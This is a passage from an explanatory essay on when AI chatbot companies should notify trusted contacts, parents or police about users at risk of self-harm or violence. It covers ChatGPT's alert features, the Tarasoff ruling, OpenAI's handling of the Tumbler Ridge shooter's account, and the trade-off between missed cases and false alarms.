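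Figures for missed cases are easier to find than figures for false alarms. In October 2025, ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI had admitted ChatGPT failed to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. Several models responded fairly reliably to people who openly described a crisis, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. That is a bad result for case A, although chatbots have improved since some of those models came out. The study rated how well replies suited people who seemed to be in crisis, so it measures missed cases better than false alarms.

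This imbalance exists because missed cases are easier to test for than false alarms. A researcher can find missed cases by writing a hundred messages as if from people in danger and seeing what the chatbot does. To measure false alarms, someone has to review many ordinary conversations and find out how the users really were. A company could start by counting how often users say they are fine when the chatbot asks, though some of them will be hiding the truth.

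Human reviewers can catch some false alarms before anyone else is told, but there may be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. With a billion weekly users, the detector in the example would produce about 11.3 million flags a week. Spending five minutes on each would require about 23,600 full-time reviewers. If they read only the conversations of users who had said yes when asked, about 2,400 would be enough.

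### Telling a friend or a parent

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature may notify a person the user has named if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. It addresses the problem of rights by getting consent first, and the person named has a week to accept the invitation. ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them, so the user has a chance to speak first. OpenAI aims to complete its human review within an hour. The notice includes nothing from the user's conversation with ChatGPT and links to expert advice on how to check in.

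OpenAI admits that a notice may not reflect exactly what the user is going through. Keeping the notice short limits the harm if it is wrong, since a friend who gets a needless message may worry and call but won't have read anything private. But a short notice also makes it hard for the friend to judge how urgent the situation is, because "Self-harm came up in a conversation" could refer to a passing thought or to a plan for tonight.

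An hour is also a long time for someone in immediate danger, so ChatGPT still has to keep talking to the user and encourage them to contact a crisis line or emergency services. The arrangement has to exist already, because someone who first names a contact during a crisis may wait days for an answer.

Users can remove their contact at any time, even during the kind of crisis for which they named one. A short delay before the removal took effect would prevent this, but it would also stop users from immediately removing a contact who had become abusive.

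OpenAI's alerts to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's are older than Trusted Contact. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported in September 2025 that signs of "acute distress" would trigger them. As with Trusted Contact, people review the case first and the recipient doesn't see the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says parents will receive only the information they need to support their teenager's safety. In August 2026 the company added notices about eating disorders.

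The alerts seem to miss a lot. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts the total at two alerts and adds that OpenAI disputes the findings. Because staff help decide whether to send each alert, the test can't show whether the software missed the messages or a reviewer dismissed them.

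A high threshold is defensible for such an intrusive step, and a history of worrying conversations is better evidence than one remark. But a teenager who explicitly describes suicidal thoughts has already given strong evidence. The institute also worries that the feature gives parents false confidence, because a mother who has switched on alerts and heard nothing may reasonably conclude that her son is all right.

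Too many alerts could also make home less safe for some teenagers, even if the alerts give no details. Some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, or about something they aren't ready to tell them, such as being gay. The reviewer should consider who will receive the alert as well as how serious the danger is, and a chatbot could ask the teenager which adult they would want alerted.

### When therapists have to break a confidence

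American therapists have had to weigh confidentiality against safety since a killing in California in 1969. A student at Berkeley had told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

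Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients may harm. The duty applies when a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. It may require warning the victim, telling the police, or taking other steps. Many other states now impose a version of the duty, while some only allow therapists to warn.

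One of the dissenting judges, William Clark, predicted that patients would confide less and that dangerous people would go untreated. Some evidence supports this. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. His estimate is hard to confirm because states change other policies at the same time.

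In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante points out that health professionals have to report patients who pose a serious threat, and that banks have to report signs of money laundering. She wants AI companies to have a comparable legal duty. In her view, no institution should set its own reporting standard when public safety is at stake.

A therapist is much better placed to make this judgment than a company, because the therapist has met the patient, knows their history, and can ask another question before deciding. OpenAI's software scans the messages of a billion people, some of whom are writing fiction, so a violent sentence in a chat is weaker evidence than the same sentence said to a therapist. A company could still owe a duty of reasonable care, but the standard for reasonable care would have to account for this weaker evidence.

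The original case also shows how little an alert may achieve by itself. The psychologist did call the police, and Tarasoff still died.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. She then killed herself (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). About 25 people were injured. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had detected and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

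The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Israel National News. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the American law firm Edelson, reports that roughly a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed her account. Some wanted to call the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

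Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's standard for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). Edelson notes that OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. This concern about false alarms is fair, though it was hard for people in Tumbler Ridge to accept.

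The attack came eight months after the ban, so the danger in June may not have been imminent in the ordinary sense. The reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still missed the case. For this reason, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that we should judge the company by its procedures and whether it followed them. Outsiders can't fully judge that, however. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

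British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But local officers had already visited the shooter's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms, which makes it less certain that another report would have changed anything.

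The case is also the best argument for alerting the police. They knew about the earlier visits and the guns, and OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios, but neither knew what the other did. Someone who knew both would have had much more reason to act. A single weak warning can therefore be worth passing on when the recipient is likely to have other information, as long as they check it quietly first and don't treat it as proof.

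Banning the account was arguably the worst available response. It cut off a troubled young person without alerting anyone who could help or intervene. It also failed to keep her off the service, because she used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

### What OpenAI changed

In the months before the shooting, OpenAI had loosened its criteria with the help of mental health, behavioural and policing experts. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company considers the danger imminent. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the June account today, it would refer the account to the police under the new rules. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and regular checks of the thresholds in the company's software.

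The minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would review accounts it had already flagged under the new standard, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this. A review would be an obvious step, since the new standard would not otherwise apply to warnings that staff had already dismissed.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they concerned, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. We therefore can't tell how many were false alarms. Anthropic also makes referrals. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two in six weeks and criticises the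 company for publishing no threshold for making them, though this is one consultant's account.

Some referrals find people worth investigating. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and described where she spent her time. OpenAI told the FBI, local police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty, as 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. He had claimed to own several guns, but his lawyer later said he had none. The court gave him eight years' probation.

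Rijo describes a more troubling case, in which a farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI reported conversations where he had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or he was answering its questions. A referral should include enough of both sides of the conversation for investigators to judge what the user meant.

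### Consent, candour and preventable deaths

The strongest argument against telling anyone about a user's suicidal thoughts is that the user hasn't consented. The life at risk is their own, and many people would confide in a chatbot only because they expect the conversation to stay private. This objection is much weaker if the user has named a contact. Otherwise, OpenAI's published policy is to offer crisis resources and urge the user to reach out, and to call the police only over danger to others. Crisis lines, by contrast, send emergency services as a last resort to callers who don't want them.

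Consent matters much less when a user threatens someone else, because the person threatened, like the former girlfriend in Florida, never agreed to take the risk. Mill's harm principle allows society to use force in such cases, and the referral isn't paternalistic. The risk of error and the objection to surveillance remain. Geist fears that a low threshold would expose innocent users to police investigations. He also thinks the same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write.

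People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that can report them. Suppose users in the worked example learn that answering yes may bring someone to their door, and the share of people at risk who answer honestly falls from 70% to 35%. About 470 people who would have admitted their thoughts now hide them, so the chatbot can't help them find a reason to get through the night or a friend to call. The alerts would have to do a lot of good for the people who still answer honestly to make up for that. Nobody has measured how large the real drop would be. It is probably smaller when users choose the contact and can see what the notice will contain.

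A company could avoid the drop by not telling users about its alerts, but then people would confide under a false impression, and they would find out as soon as a few cases reached the news.

This argument applies to violence as well. Many people have violent thoughts that horrify them and that they will never act on, and they need to be able to tell someone. If they fear being reported to the police, they may tell no one. Someone planning an attack may also become more careful, although they were unlikely to use a chatbot for counselling anyway.

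The argument for alerts is that some of these deaths are preventable, and that a chatbot that can only send messages can't help someone who has stopped reading them. It is most persuasive when someone has stated a clear intention and won't take any step to stay safe. It is weaker when it relies on hindsight. The warning signs in one account look obvious after a shooting, but we would also need to know how many of the similar accounts OpenAI reviewed that June belonged to people who never hurt anyone. The company should have reported them all if there were five, but reporting fifty thousand would have sent police to a great many frightened teenagers.

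Much of the argument about when a company should report someone is about what happens to that person afterwards. Police forces can make this choice easier by responding more gently. A visit from a mental health worker, or a call to a school counsellor who knows the student, does less harm to an innocent person than armed officers do, so the threshold rule justifies acting on weaker evidence.

The companies' own incentives are a poor guide to where the threshold should be. Until recently, they faced few consequences for missing a case, and Giansante argued that this encouraged inaction. The danger that they will report too many people is now growing, because they are sued over missed cases while users suffer most of the harm from false alarms. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports that 30 new suits concern Tumbler Ridge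 alone, and The Logic reports that Canadian ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its practices.

Publishing referral numbers would make both failings easier to see. Geist wants companies to disclose their standards for escalating a case and to report each year how often they pass information to the authorities. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. As Rijo notes, the company has not committed to including referral counts by country. Even those counts would be incomplete without the number of referrals that police investigated and found harmless.
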